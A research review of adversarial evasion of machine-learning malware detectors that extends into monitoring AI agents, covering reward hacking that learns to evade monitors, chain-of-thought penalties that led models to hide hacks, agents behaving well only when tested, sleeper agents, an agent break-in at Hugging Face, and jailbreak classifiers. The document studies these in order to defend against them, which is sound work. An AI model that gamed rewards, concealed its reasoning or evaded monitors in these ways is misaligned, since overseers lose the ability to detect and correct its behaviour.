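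The 2% for MAB-Malware is especially low for a generator that evaded MalConv 98% of the time in tests by Song and colleagues. When Song's team aimed it directly at commercial engines, it evaded them up to 48.3% of the time. The two studies used different files and products, so the gap between 2% and 48.3% is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of the products' apparent strength came from the attacker having practised on a different model.

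*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds a similar gap for image classifiers. Attacks with reported success rates above 95% using fewer than 1,000 queries did worse against real cloud services. The paper attributes this gap to common mistakes in earlier experiments.

The 15.9% is now mainly of historical interest, since the AI agents that Yuan and colleagues tested in 2026 succeeded against commercial products in 79% of runs. The two figures measure different things, because each run allowed several attempts and the agents had far more freedom than a fixed set of changes allows. But the agents also faced products that watched programs run, while the versions on VirusTotal may lack some of the layers customers get.

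### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Many attacks in this literature follow the gradient, or slope, of a detector's score. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a team from universities and industry, questioned whether anyone outside research does this. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who had.

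One explanation is that attackers have easier methods, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues for systems that search network traffic for break-ins. Outsiders have no access to the deployed model's gradients, and these systems are not designed to answer their queries. The measurements of the traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. Changing traffic blindly is more practical because it requires no access to the model or knowledge of it. On this view, most defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources and achieve little.

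The Gmail case is a partial reply. Google had published the model's parameters, so computing gradients was easy, and Nasr and colleagues argue that fooling Magika took less work than hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner. They add that an attacker could run much the same search without gradients by trying random changes. But the attack was a demonstration by researchers who worked with the Gmail team, so it shows that a gradient attack can be the easy option, but not whether any criminal has used one.

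An older case fits the sceptics' view better. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, Hoffman (2021) describes how researchers reverse-engineered a commercial antivirus engine based on machine learning. They found that the engine strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless software, and that they could get malware past it by attaching those sequences. This flaw is typical of learned models, but the researchers exploited it by studying the product carefully, without using gradients.

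The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that attackers use one particular method, but attackers could still be evading learned detectors all the time by other means. For defenders, the lesson is to test against blind and random changes as well as sophisticated ones. The lack of known cases is also only weak evidence that attackers don't use the method, because defenders can seldom tell from a file that gets through how its author chose the changes, and they may not be able to tell whether an AI wrote it.

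### Several models, changing models and suspicious queries

A company can make evasion harder without improving any single model. The simplest way is to use several different models, though how much this helps depends on how the product combines their verdicts. If it flags a file whenever any model does, an attacker has to fool them all, but two models that each flag 1% of harmless files can together flag up to 2%, and the company has to raise the thresholds to compensate. If it takes a majority vote, false alarms are less of a problem, but the attacker can ignore some of the models.

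The models also have to make different mistakes. Most of the files that MAB-Malware got past one research detector also got past another with a quite different design. The Gmail experiments suggest that an attacker can prepare for a mix of models by training a varied set of substitute models.

StratDef, a defence that Nti describes, strategically chooses which models to build and when to use each, so that an attacker is less certain which model will check a file. This should help most against an attack that needs many consistent answers from the same model, and less against a file that fools every model in the collection.

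Another approach is to have the detector remember past queries, so that it can notice when an attacker alters a file step by step and submits many similar versions. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that defences that reject similar queries, such as Blacklight and PIHA, had remarkable success against the best black-box attacks of the time, but concludes that they are not yet secure. MalProtect, which was designed for malware detectors, combines several warning signs rather than relying on similarity alone. The MalProtect paper reports that it lowered evasion rates in several scenarios, including some in which the attacker adapted to it.

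A more basic problem for query detection is that recent attackers, such as REPLICANT and Yuan's agents, need few queries. An attacker can also buy an antivirus product and test files on a computer the vendor cannot see, as long as the product's relevant layers run there.

### A layered detector under attack

Until recently, nobody outside the antivirus companies could measure how much each layer contributes. Ponte and colleagues built their own three-layer detector, OBELISK, to find out. Its layers are a set of 236 signatures, a tree model that uses EMBER's features, and Nebula, a neural network that reads reports of a program's behaviour in an emulator. They trained the models on about 100,000 files and set each version of the system to a false alarm rate of about 1%.

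The researchers then added content to 700 malicious files to simulate four attackers. One knew nothing about the system, one knew the signatures, one had the tree model, and one had both. In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did.

The attacks seem to have made the files *easier* for signatures to catch, which qualifies what looks like strong evidence for secrecy. Before the attacks, signatures correctly settled only about 13% of the test files, or roughly 28% of the malware if nearly all the matches were malicious. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) had already reported this effect in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, where their attack borrowed content from harmless programs and some of it matched a malware signature. An attacker who knows the signatures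 can avoid such content, which returns detection to about its original level.

The 2026 test may also overstate how well the signatures work. The team collected the signatures in April 2025, but the malware dated from 2022, which gave analysts three years to write signatures for it. The signatures would match new malware less often.

Signatures are difficult to keep secret because many products store them on customers' computers, but they are easy to replace after a leak. Easy replacement is one of the two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for relying on a secret. An attacker would struggle to extract Gmail's key, but Google would have to train a new model to replace it.

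Speed was the other main influence on security. The standard version of OBELISK sent every file that the tree model did not flag to the emulator. This was the most robust version overall, but it took at least four seconds per file on average because nearly all harmless programs had to go through the slow emulator. Versions that let the tree model clear files by itself were about ten times faster. The version quickest to train still caught about 96% of unaltered malware, but an attacker could get past it by fooling the tree model alone.

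That version's behaviour model, its last line of defence, also stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. It had trained on only 3,373 reports, the cases that were difficult for the earlier layers. A model trained on all 67,611 reports did somewhat better. Designers could easily overlook this weakness, since the smaller training set had little effect on ordinary accuracy.

These findings qualify the 2025 study, in which a system trained only on files that signatures had missed was more robust than models trained on everything. Only that system used signatures. In 2026 every version had them, and training on less data made the system weaker, so the earlier advantage probably came from the signatures. The 2025 signatures also flagged about 0.9% of harmless files, which left little room for other false alarms under a 1% limit. OBELISK excludes every signature that caused a false alarm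 in the training data.

Real attackers could do better than these tests suggest, because Ponte and colleagues did not try to fool the behaviour model and prepared their attacks on the first layers or a substitute, without querying the whole system. They also point out that even a failed attack can do damage, because altered files that reach the emulator slow the product down. An attacker might exploit this to overload it.

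### Drift and retraining

Drift weakens a product's detectors even if nobody attacks them. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors trained on the same files from 2017 or earlier. It tested them, without retraining, on files from the same period and on files dated 2019 to 2022. The robustness score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much altered malware a detector still caught as the attacker made larger changes.

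| Detector | F1, files from the training period | F1, files from 2019–2022 | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model with EMBER's features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a neural network that reads raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| NGramConv, another such network | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| MalConv with voting by fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

At release, a company would have had no reason to prefer the tree model to MalConv, but a few years later the difference between them was large. NGramConv's performance held up fairly well under drift but fell sharply under attack, so a detector that withstands drift is not necessarily hard to evade. Drift may not explain the whole decline, because the later files came from a different collection and were dated by timestamps that malware authors can forge.

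Chunk voting did not make MalConv more robust here, although it had helped a lot in tests by Gibert and colleagues. Some attacks in *EXE-Bench* added megabytes of content, which can exceed what a chunk-voting certificate covers. Certified detectors can also be too slow for a product. By the benchmark's speed scores, MalConv took about 0.02 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, while a version that votes on copies with randomly deleted bytes took about 1.7 seconds.

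Companies deal with drift by retraining their models on new files. Someone has to label those files first, by hand or by running them in a sandbox, and Jurečková and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit the outdated model in the meantime. Retraining can also create weaknesses. In Hoffman's example, a company updates its antivirus with data from all its customers and aims for high accuracy or few false alarms. The model may then learn a new shortcut that an attacker can use against any one customer, such as a government network. Hardening the model against such attacks may make it worse at recognising new malware. A robustness test therefore applies only to the version tested, unless the design guarantees robustness, as with MalSets, whose F1 score stayed the same when the retraining data included attacked apps.

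In April 2026, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, examined whether a detector can adapt to drift and resist attacks at the same time. They studied AdvDA, which is designed for companies that can label only a few new files. One neural network turns each file, represented as an image, into a list of features. A second tries to tell from those features whether the file is old or new. Training minimises

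*L*<sub>old</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub> *L*<sub>new</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> Ω,

where the first two terms are the classification errors on old and new files, Ω measures how well the second network can tell them apart, and the two *λ*s are weights. Keeping Ω small forces the first network to describe old and new files in similar terms, so that what the detector learned from old malware also applies to new malware.

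The old malware dated from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, the team updated the detector with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on the next month's malware. They used two attacks. The first, a white-box attack, slightly changed every pixel of a file's image without producing a program. The second, MalGuise, altered real programs using only the detector's score.

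To harden the detector, they replaced ordinary files in the training data with attacked ones, either among only the new files or among both the new and old files. The table gives averages over five months and over false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The image attack is the stronger of the two versions they tested.

| Training | Evasion rate, image attack | Evasion rate, MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
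|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Weak image attacks, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Strong image attacks, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Each defence worked against the attack used to train it, but none gave much protection against the other attack. The image attack changes everything slightly, while MalGuise changes a few places in the program, so learning to ignore one kind of change does not help with the other. Training on old malware altered by MalGuise reduced the evasion rate by only two more percentage points, but the detector then missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware.

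The 100% figures are only upper bounds, like other feature-space results. The MalGuise results are more realistic but probably too favourable to the defender. To compare all the detectors on the same files, the team attacked only malware that every detector had caught. One detector caught less than a third of all malware, so the remaining files were mostly easy to recognise. Some tests had fewer than 100 files. The undefended detector's low evasion rate is also partly due to its design. The same attack evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time, and Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that a network trained on images is not very sensitive to small local changes.

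The results are encouraging for a company worried about MalGuise. Training on attacked versions of the new files took about half an hour per update and hardly affected ordinary detection. To cover both attacks, Li, Akil and Bertino propose running two models, each hardened against one of them, and flagging a file if either model does. They have not built this system, and they note that its effect on false alarms would need careful testing. Both models would also have to be hardened again with every update, and the system would offer no assurance against a third kind of attack.

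## How far monitors of AI agents resemble malware detectors

Malware can pass an analysis without any change to its file by behaving harmlessly in a sandbox. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could come to do something similar, and that people who test and monitor agents should learn from malware analysts' decades of work on this problem.

### The case for the comparison

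Malware analysts call a check for an artificial environment a "red pill" and an attempt to hide the environment from such checks a "blue pill", after the film *The Matrix*. Malware authors at first disguised their files. When defenders began running suspicious programs in sandboxes, malware authors responded with programs that crash, stall or imitate harmless software under observation. According to Aonzo and colleagues, many of the core ideas have stayed the same for decades, while both sides have kept refining how they carry them out.

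They expect agents to acquire similar behaviour when the agents work over many steps, can examine their surroundings with tools, and are trained or selected in a way that makes it useful to appear safe. Malware looks for technical traces of a sandbox. An agent can also consider whether its actions seem to have real consequences, using clues such as the wording of its instructions or the files it finds. This is a single yes-or-no question, and neural networks are good at combining many weak clues to answer it.

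Researchers have separately found several of the elements needed for an agent to behave well only when tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell a test from real use. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as a different year in the prompt, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment tests. But *Evasive Intelligence* contains no experiments, and it does not estimate how often an agent not trained to deceive would behave well only when tested.

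Aonzo and colleagues recommend that testers start by listing what an agent can observe and what incentives it faces. Testers should then run the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result. They should also let the agent work with realistic systems that block irreversible actions, and compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in ordinary tests. If an agent repeatedly examines its environment, they should treat this as a warning sign and limit what it can do. After deployment, they should repeat the audits at unpredictable times.

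People write malware to cause harm, whereas companies deploy agents to do useful work. Agents cause harm only in certain conditions, such as when their goal is badly specified, their instructions conflict or a user manipulates them. The article does not claim that agents are malware.

Most of the article compares tests of agents to malware sandboxes. The generators described earlier search for a version of a program that a detector will not flag, and this search is the more relevant comparison for a monitor that reads trajectories every day.

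### Comparing the parts

| | Malware detector | Monitor of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | A program file, or a record of what the program did | A trajectory |
| What evasion has to preserve | The program's harmful function | Whatever the misbehaviour gains, such as a reward for finishing the task |
| Where feedback comes from | Queries to the detector or a substitute | Rewards in training; visible reactions, such as blocked actions, in use |
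| Who searches for evasive versions | An outside attacker | The agent's training process, a person directing the agent, or possibly the agent |

An agent's trajectory is more like the report of a sandbox run than a program file. Many attacks on malware detectors add content that never runs. Tool calls have no exact equivalent, because every call is carried out. But an agent's messages and written reasoning may have no effect, and a language model monitor still uses them as evidence. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that a monitor could correctly flag a violation when given only the agent's final answer, then approve it when also given the agent's reasoning.

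The meaning of an agent's action also depends more on context than it does with malware. In one experiment in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents had permission to use a resource in one setting but not in another, so the same use was legitimate work in the first and a violation in the second. Malware detection involves some of this ambiguity too, since a program that uploads files may be stealing them or making a backup. But a monitor of agents also has to know what each agent is allowed to do in each job.

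The design of monotone detectors, whose score can never fall, is harder to borrow for monitors of AI agents. If a user gives permission halfway through a job, a monitor should be able to lower its score. A monotone monitor could not, unless it handled permissions separately and scored only the actions that exceeded them.

Just as altered malware must still work, an agent must still finish its task, but this requirement does not always restrain the agent. In the experiment with the restricted resource, training for task success led agents to complete more real work. It also sharply increased violations when agents lacked permission to use the resource, because using it helped them do more work.

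In another experiment in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, the reward depended on a reported score rather than on the state of the system the agent was supposed to repair. With training, the score rose almost to its maximum while progress on the repair declined. Unlike malware, which is useless to its author once it stops working, an agent can fail at its work and still earn full reward if the check is weak. The violation rates come from 48 attempts per setting, so small differences mean little, but these changes were large.

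Defenders have one advantage with AI agents that they lack with malware. A malware generator cannot succeed by making the malware harmless, because the malware is meant to do harm. An agent in training can often earn its reward by doing the task properly, so a penalty for misbehaviour can push it towards honest work as well as towards concealment.

A deployed agent usually gets less feedback than a malware author who can test files in private. It may notice when the system blocks an action or a person steps in, but it may never learn the monitor's verdict on most of its steps. Unless it keeps a memory between jobs, it also loses what it learned each time a job ends.

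Training can provide far more feedback. In the main experiment of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a model produced 256 answers in each of 400 rounds, or about 102,000 per run. That is roughly twice the 50,000 changes each of Anderson's malware agents could make in training, but less than a tenth of the estimated 1.3 million verdicts MalGAN used.

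### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. This can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the developers intended. An obvious remedy is to have a monitor read each attempt and to subtract a penalty from the reward when it flags one. The agent then learns from the monitor's verdicts much as MalGAN's generator learned from a detector's, and it can learn to evade the monitor without anyone intending it to.

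Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. It earned 3 points if its program passed a set of tests and 0.5 if the program compiled, but a loophole let it replace the tests. It wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the training algorithm made those that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose that all 16 answers exploit the loophole, and that the monitor flags 12 of them, with a penalty of 3 points each. The flagged answers end up with 0.5 points and the other four with 3.5. The average is 1.25, so training reinforces whatever the four unflagged answers have in common. If one of the 16 had solved the problem honestly and not been flagged, it would also have scored 3.5, and training would have reinforced honest work too.

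*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the agent's choice in a simple model. Each strategy *a* brings a reward *r*(*a*) and has a probability *d*(*a*) of detection. The agent chooses the strategy that maximises

*U*(*a*) = *r*(*a*) − *λ d*(*a*),

where *λ* is the weight the agent places on being caught. For any reward *r*, let *φ*(*r*) be the lowest detection probability at which the agent can obtain at least that much. The model assumes that more reward requires more exposure, at a rate that never falls. The agent then maximises *r* − *λφ*(*r*), which usually means taking more reward until the slope of *φ* reaches 1/*λ*.

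For example, let *φ*(*r*) = 0.1*r*², and suppose honest work would yield less than 0.5. With *λ* = 2, the agent takes a reward of 2.5 and has a 62.5% chance of detection. With *λ* = 5, it takes a reward of 1 and has a 10% chance of detection. The heavier penalty reduces the gain from hacking by 60% and alarms by 84%, so a developer who counted only alarms would overestimate the improvement.

Baum (2026) uses a similar analysis in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* to argue more generally that if breaking a rule yields more reward than obeying it, even after penalties, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what people want. More training may then make the agent better at evasion and less safe. Separate training in good behaviour may not help if the agent can distinguish it from task training. Baum thinks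 better monitors would help but would not remove the incentive to break rules.

Experiments by Wong and colleagues support part of this argument. They tested two kinds of monitor, a judge (a much larger language model that read each answer) and a probe (a small classifier that read the model's internal activity). Both had false alarm rates of about 5% on validation data. Each experiment was repeated ten times, and with either monitor most runs still ended in reward hacking.

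The monitors failed mainly because their errors followed patterns, not because they made too many. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that gave the correct verdict except for random errors in 10% or 30% of cases. These did at least as well as the real monitors, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training, because the agent could learn nothing from random errors. Lowd and Meek found much the same in 2005 with two spam filters, the more accurate of which was easier to defeat.

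Whether hacking earns more than an honest attempt depends on the monitor's accuracy. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, hacking earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it earns an average of about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.3 = 1.25 points, where the 0.3 is the average loss to false alarms. By the same calculation, hacking earns more once accuracy falls below about 82%. A monitor can start above this level and fall below it as the agent adapts.

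The judges lost accuracy. Wong and colleagues took answers from three runs in which the model had trained against one judge and showed them to three other judges that were not used in the training.

| Judge | Used in training | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 33% |
| GLM 5.1 | No | 30% |

This resembles a transfer attack, and it means a developer cannot assume a second language model will catch what the first missed. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for GLM 5.1 from 12% to 48%, and Wong and colleagues say stronger judges or better instructions might have improved the results.

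It is less clear what the model learned. When it trained against a judge, more of its hacks came with explanatory text, which rose from 5% to 29% of cases in one category. But the correlation between this text and the judge's errors was only −0.03, so the text explains almost none of the loss of accuracy. When the model trained against a probe, it first exploited errors the probe already made. Later, its internal activity also changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. Malware has no close equivalent to this change, because modifying a file does not affect how the attacker thinks.

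### Suppressing hacking without teaching evasion

A stronger penalty reduced hacking but increased the risk of evasion. When the monitor had little influence on the reward, the model hacked despite occasional penalties. At the strongest setting with penalties proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into returning only wrong answers that kept the score low.

Wong and colleagues also tried discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them. When the monitor was a probe, this prevented the changes in the model's internal activity, though the model could still exploit the probe's existing errors. Discarding answers brought no benefit with judges.

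Making the task easier also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy ones. An agent that can earn its reward honestly has less to gain from a loophole. Malware researchers have no comparable remedy because they cannot give the attacker a harmless way to achieve the same goal.

More capable judges held up better in training, even though all the judges had performed similarly beforehand. A static accuracy test was therefore a poor guide to which monitor to use. Letting a judge reason before it answered helped one model and made another worse.

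Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and in the other by inventing facts for a biography. They used lower thresholds, easier problems and better judges, or discarded flagged answers when the monitor was a probe. Compared with no monitor, the improved judge cut hacking by 23 percentage points on the medical task and 86 on the biographies. An improved probe cut it by 22 points on the medical task but only 9 on the biographies.

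Lowering the threshold causes fewer problems in training than in use. A false alarm from an antivirus product interrupts a customer or takes an analyst's time, while one in training only makes a single reward slightly wrong. Many false alarms would still discourage honest answers, and none of the methods eliminated hacking without reducing performance at least somewhat.

The study used one small model that did not write out its reasoning, and tasks with loopholes the researchers already knew about. Larger agents may evade monitors in more sophisticated ways. But the results show that an agent can learn evasion from ordinary penalties, without a separate generator or instructions to evade.

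### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this reasoning, and developers might be tempted to penalise any of it that reveals an intention to cheat. Baker and colleagues tested such penalties in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025). According to Wong and colleagues' summary, the penalties can fail to stop the misbehaviour and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning, in which case the developer loses a source of evidence.

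Google found a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

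During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Meanwhile, signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures measure different things, so the 61% does not mean that open hacking fell by that much. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the signs, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, about 10%, while silent hacks would rise from 11 to 46. The fourfold increase in silent hacks is more worrying, because a monitor that relied on explicit mentions would miss them all.

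Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning from the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which suggests that the penalty caused their decline in the first run. Because the comparison concerns what the model wrote, it does not show that the penalty increased hacking, which may rise by itself when a task has a loophole. Google uses the case to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

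Other companies have made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI discovered that some of the models grading its agents could also read the agents' reasoning, and it asked Redwood to comment on its investigation.

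OpenAI found no clear effect on the grades or on a standard measure of how easy the reasoning is to monitor. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agreed, saying that the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models. But the evidence could not rule out an effect on things the model rarely mentions in its reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and received a lower grade each time, about 15 trajectories in a million would have been penalized for it. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might have learned to stop mentioning the goal while the standard measure stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance of this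 kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

The results of the accidents at Google and OpenAI are therefore consistent with each other. Google's penalty applied directly to the behaviour the researchers then measured, while OpenAI's graders served other purposes and hardly seemed to respond to the reasoning. The pressure needed to change what a model writes probably depends on the kind of statement, and nobody has reliably established how much the rare statements that matter most can withstand before they change.

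Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough. Redwood points out that training on a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, and that a new model can inherit habits from older models whose outputs it trained on. Redwood thinks both could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning.

### What the defender controls

Monitoring an AI agent is easier than detecting malware in several ways, because the defender controls how the agent is trained. An antivirus company does not control how the files it receives were made, whereas an AI company can decide which behaviour to reward, remove loopholes before training starts and keep a monitor's verdicts out of the reward. A monitor not used in training can still make mistakes, but the agent has had no chance to learn directly from its verdicts.

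The company can also limit what an agent can do and find out. As Aonzo and colleagues recommend, it can grant only the permissions needed for the job, limit how often the agent can repeat an action, and require extra approval for consequential steps. These measures reduce the harm from the monitor's mistakes. Hiding details of the monitor may also help, though Carlini's advice against relying on secrecy applies here too, especially when the agent can read the company's files.

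A malware file contains nothing comparable to an AI agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In a later post, OpenAI says that its models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but that this may change.

This advantage could weaken. Models differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning, and Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusual skill at this was discovered only after researchers had built a benchmark to measure it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a September 2026 TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that allows it to work outside the usual sequence of thoughts. If nobody can read more of a model's reasoning,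 a monitor will depend more on actions, as malware detectors do.

Control over training also helps less when a person deliberately uses an agent to cause harm. The developer's training rewards do not affect that person's aims, and the person can rephrase a request that fails or divide the work among several accounts. Permissions and records of past use still help.

### Intent and uncertain labels

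An agent without a harmful purpose has less reason than malware to hide, so a monitor usually faces no adversary. But the lack of a fixed purpose also makes an agent harder to judge. Once analysts have identified a malicious file, they can block every copy of it. An agent may do a thousand jobs properly and misbehave in the next, so a good record offers limited reassurance, and the label has to apply to a trajectory, or even a single step, rather than to the agent.

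Aonzo and colleagues add that harmful steps can look ordinary. An agent may approve a payment, change a setting or silence an alert, and each can be right or wrong depending on facts outside the trajectory. A monitor without those facts will either miss some violations or flag a lot of normal work.

Even after a model takes a harmful action, it may be hard to say what went wrong. Anthropic distinguishes a model that does not notice the harm from one that recognises it and goes ahead, because the two need different safeguards. To tell them apart, its researchers consider what the model seemed to believe and which alternatives it had. They also consider its written reasoning, though they treat this with caution, and repeat the run with small changes to see whether the behaviour changes. These checks are more informative than a vote among antivirus engines, but each case takes much more work.

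The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that agents' motives can remain uncertain. Wong and colleagues describe it as an attempt to retrieve the answers to a cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded that most of the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored. Both accounts agree that the agents misbehaved, so the incident provides a clear label for a monitor that only has to flag the break-in, but not for one that has to recognise the intention behind it.

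Real cases are also scarce. Kaspersky counts malicious files in the millions, while *AutoMonitor-Bench* contains about 1,500 samples of misbehaviour. Researchers can produce more examples by giving agents tasks with known loopholes, as Wong and colleagues did. These examples can be labelled reliably, but hacks in real deployments are likely to be more varied and harder to define.

A monitor that learns from staged cases may learn the wrong distinction, as Drebin did when it partly learned to tell app stores apart. If the misbehaviour in a monitor's training data came mostly from artificial tests and the harmless work from real users, the monitor could learn to recognise the tests. It would then score well on new staged examples but miss misbehaviour in ordinary work. Collecting harmless trajectories from the same tests would remove that shortcut, but developers would still need real incidents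 to find out how well the monitor works outside the tests.

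## Training monitors to withstand attack

Developers can train a monitor on staged misbehaviour, much as antivirus companies train detectors on malware they have collected. It is less clear whether such a monitor can recognise kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training data, or withstand someone trying to evade it. The main benchmark for monitors tests recognition of unfamiliar misbehaviour but includes no attacker. Companies have tested resistance to evasion in products that face persistent attackers, but most of those products monitor conversations rather than agents.

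### Training on known misbehaviour

AutoMonitor-Bench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in January 2026, sorts its 3,010 test cases into three categories. Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases) include harmful answers and insecure code. In sycophancy and bias (962 cases), a model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one that the prompt suggests. In specification gaming (876 cases), a model exploits a loophole in how a task is defined or scored, so it appears to succeed without doing what was asked. For example, it might write a program that contains the expected test results instead of computing them.

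Each bad case has a harmless counterpart for the same task. To get clear examples of gaming, the researchers wrote loopholes and misplaced incentives into the tasks, and two reviewers had to agree that a response was gaming rather than incompetence. These choices make the labels more reliable but the cases less natural.

The share of misbehaviour missed ranged from less than 10% to about 70% across the 22 models tested as monitors (12 proprietary and 10 open). Rewording their instructions usually reduced either misses or false alarms but increased the other. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to quote evidence for its verdict, its miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Qwen3-14B was an exception, with slightly fewer false alarms and a third fewer misses.

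Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on up to 153,581 further samples. Training on unsafe code cut its miss rate for unsafe code from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code, a kind of misbehaviour the researchers describe as unseen in training. A monitor trained on all the data missed 70% of these cases, still more than the 49% missed before any fine-tuning.

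This looks like the uneven protection that Lucas and colleagues found when they trained malware detectors on one attack and tested them on another. However, part of the decline may come from a change in how readily the monitor raises an alarm. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model twice the size and reported both error rates. The table shows the larger model's results for specification gaming in code.

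| Training data | Gaming caught | Harmless work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 47% |
| Unsafe code | 10% | 1% |
| Harmful answers to questions | 56% | 19% |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 85% | 79% |
| Sycophantic reasoning, without the written steps | 41% | 22% |
| Sycophantic reasoning, with the written steps | 72% | 68% |

Before fine-tuning, the larger monitor was barely better than chance. Training on unsafe code made it miss 90% of the gaming, but also made its alarms much more likely to be correct. Training on harmful answers left the catch rate almost unchanged and cut false alarms by more than half, an improvement on a kind of misbehaviour absent from that training data. The training was therefore more useful than the miss rates alone suggest. To settle how much it helped, researchers would need the monitors to give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so that they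 could compare them at the same false alarm rate.

The experiment also provides little evidence of how well the monitor would withstand attack. Yang and colleagues gathered the training samples in the same way as the test cases, and did not search for versions that the monitor would miss. They trained it on a wide range of examples, but not adversarially.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The most extensive tests against determined attackers come from work on stopping people from misusing chatbots. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described two classifiers that guard a language model, one reading the user's request and the other the model's reply. They trained both on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single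 strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made three changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their classifier judges a reply together with the request that prompted it. A model that needs little compute screens all the traffic, and one that needs more checks only what the first flags as suspicious. In the final version, the first model is a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reads internal activity that the guarded model produces anyway.

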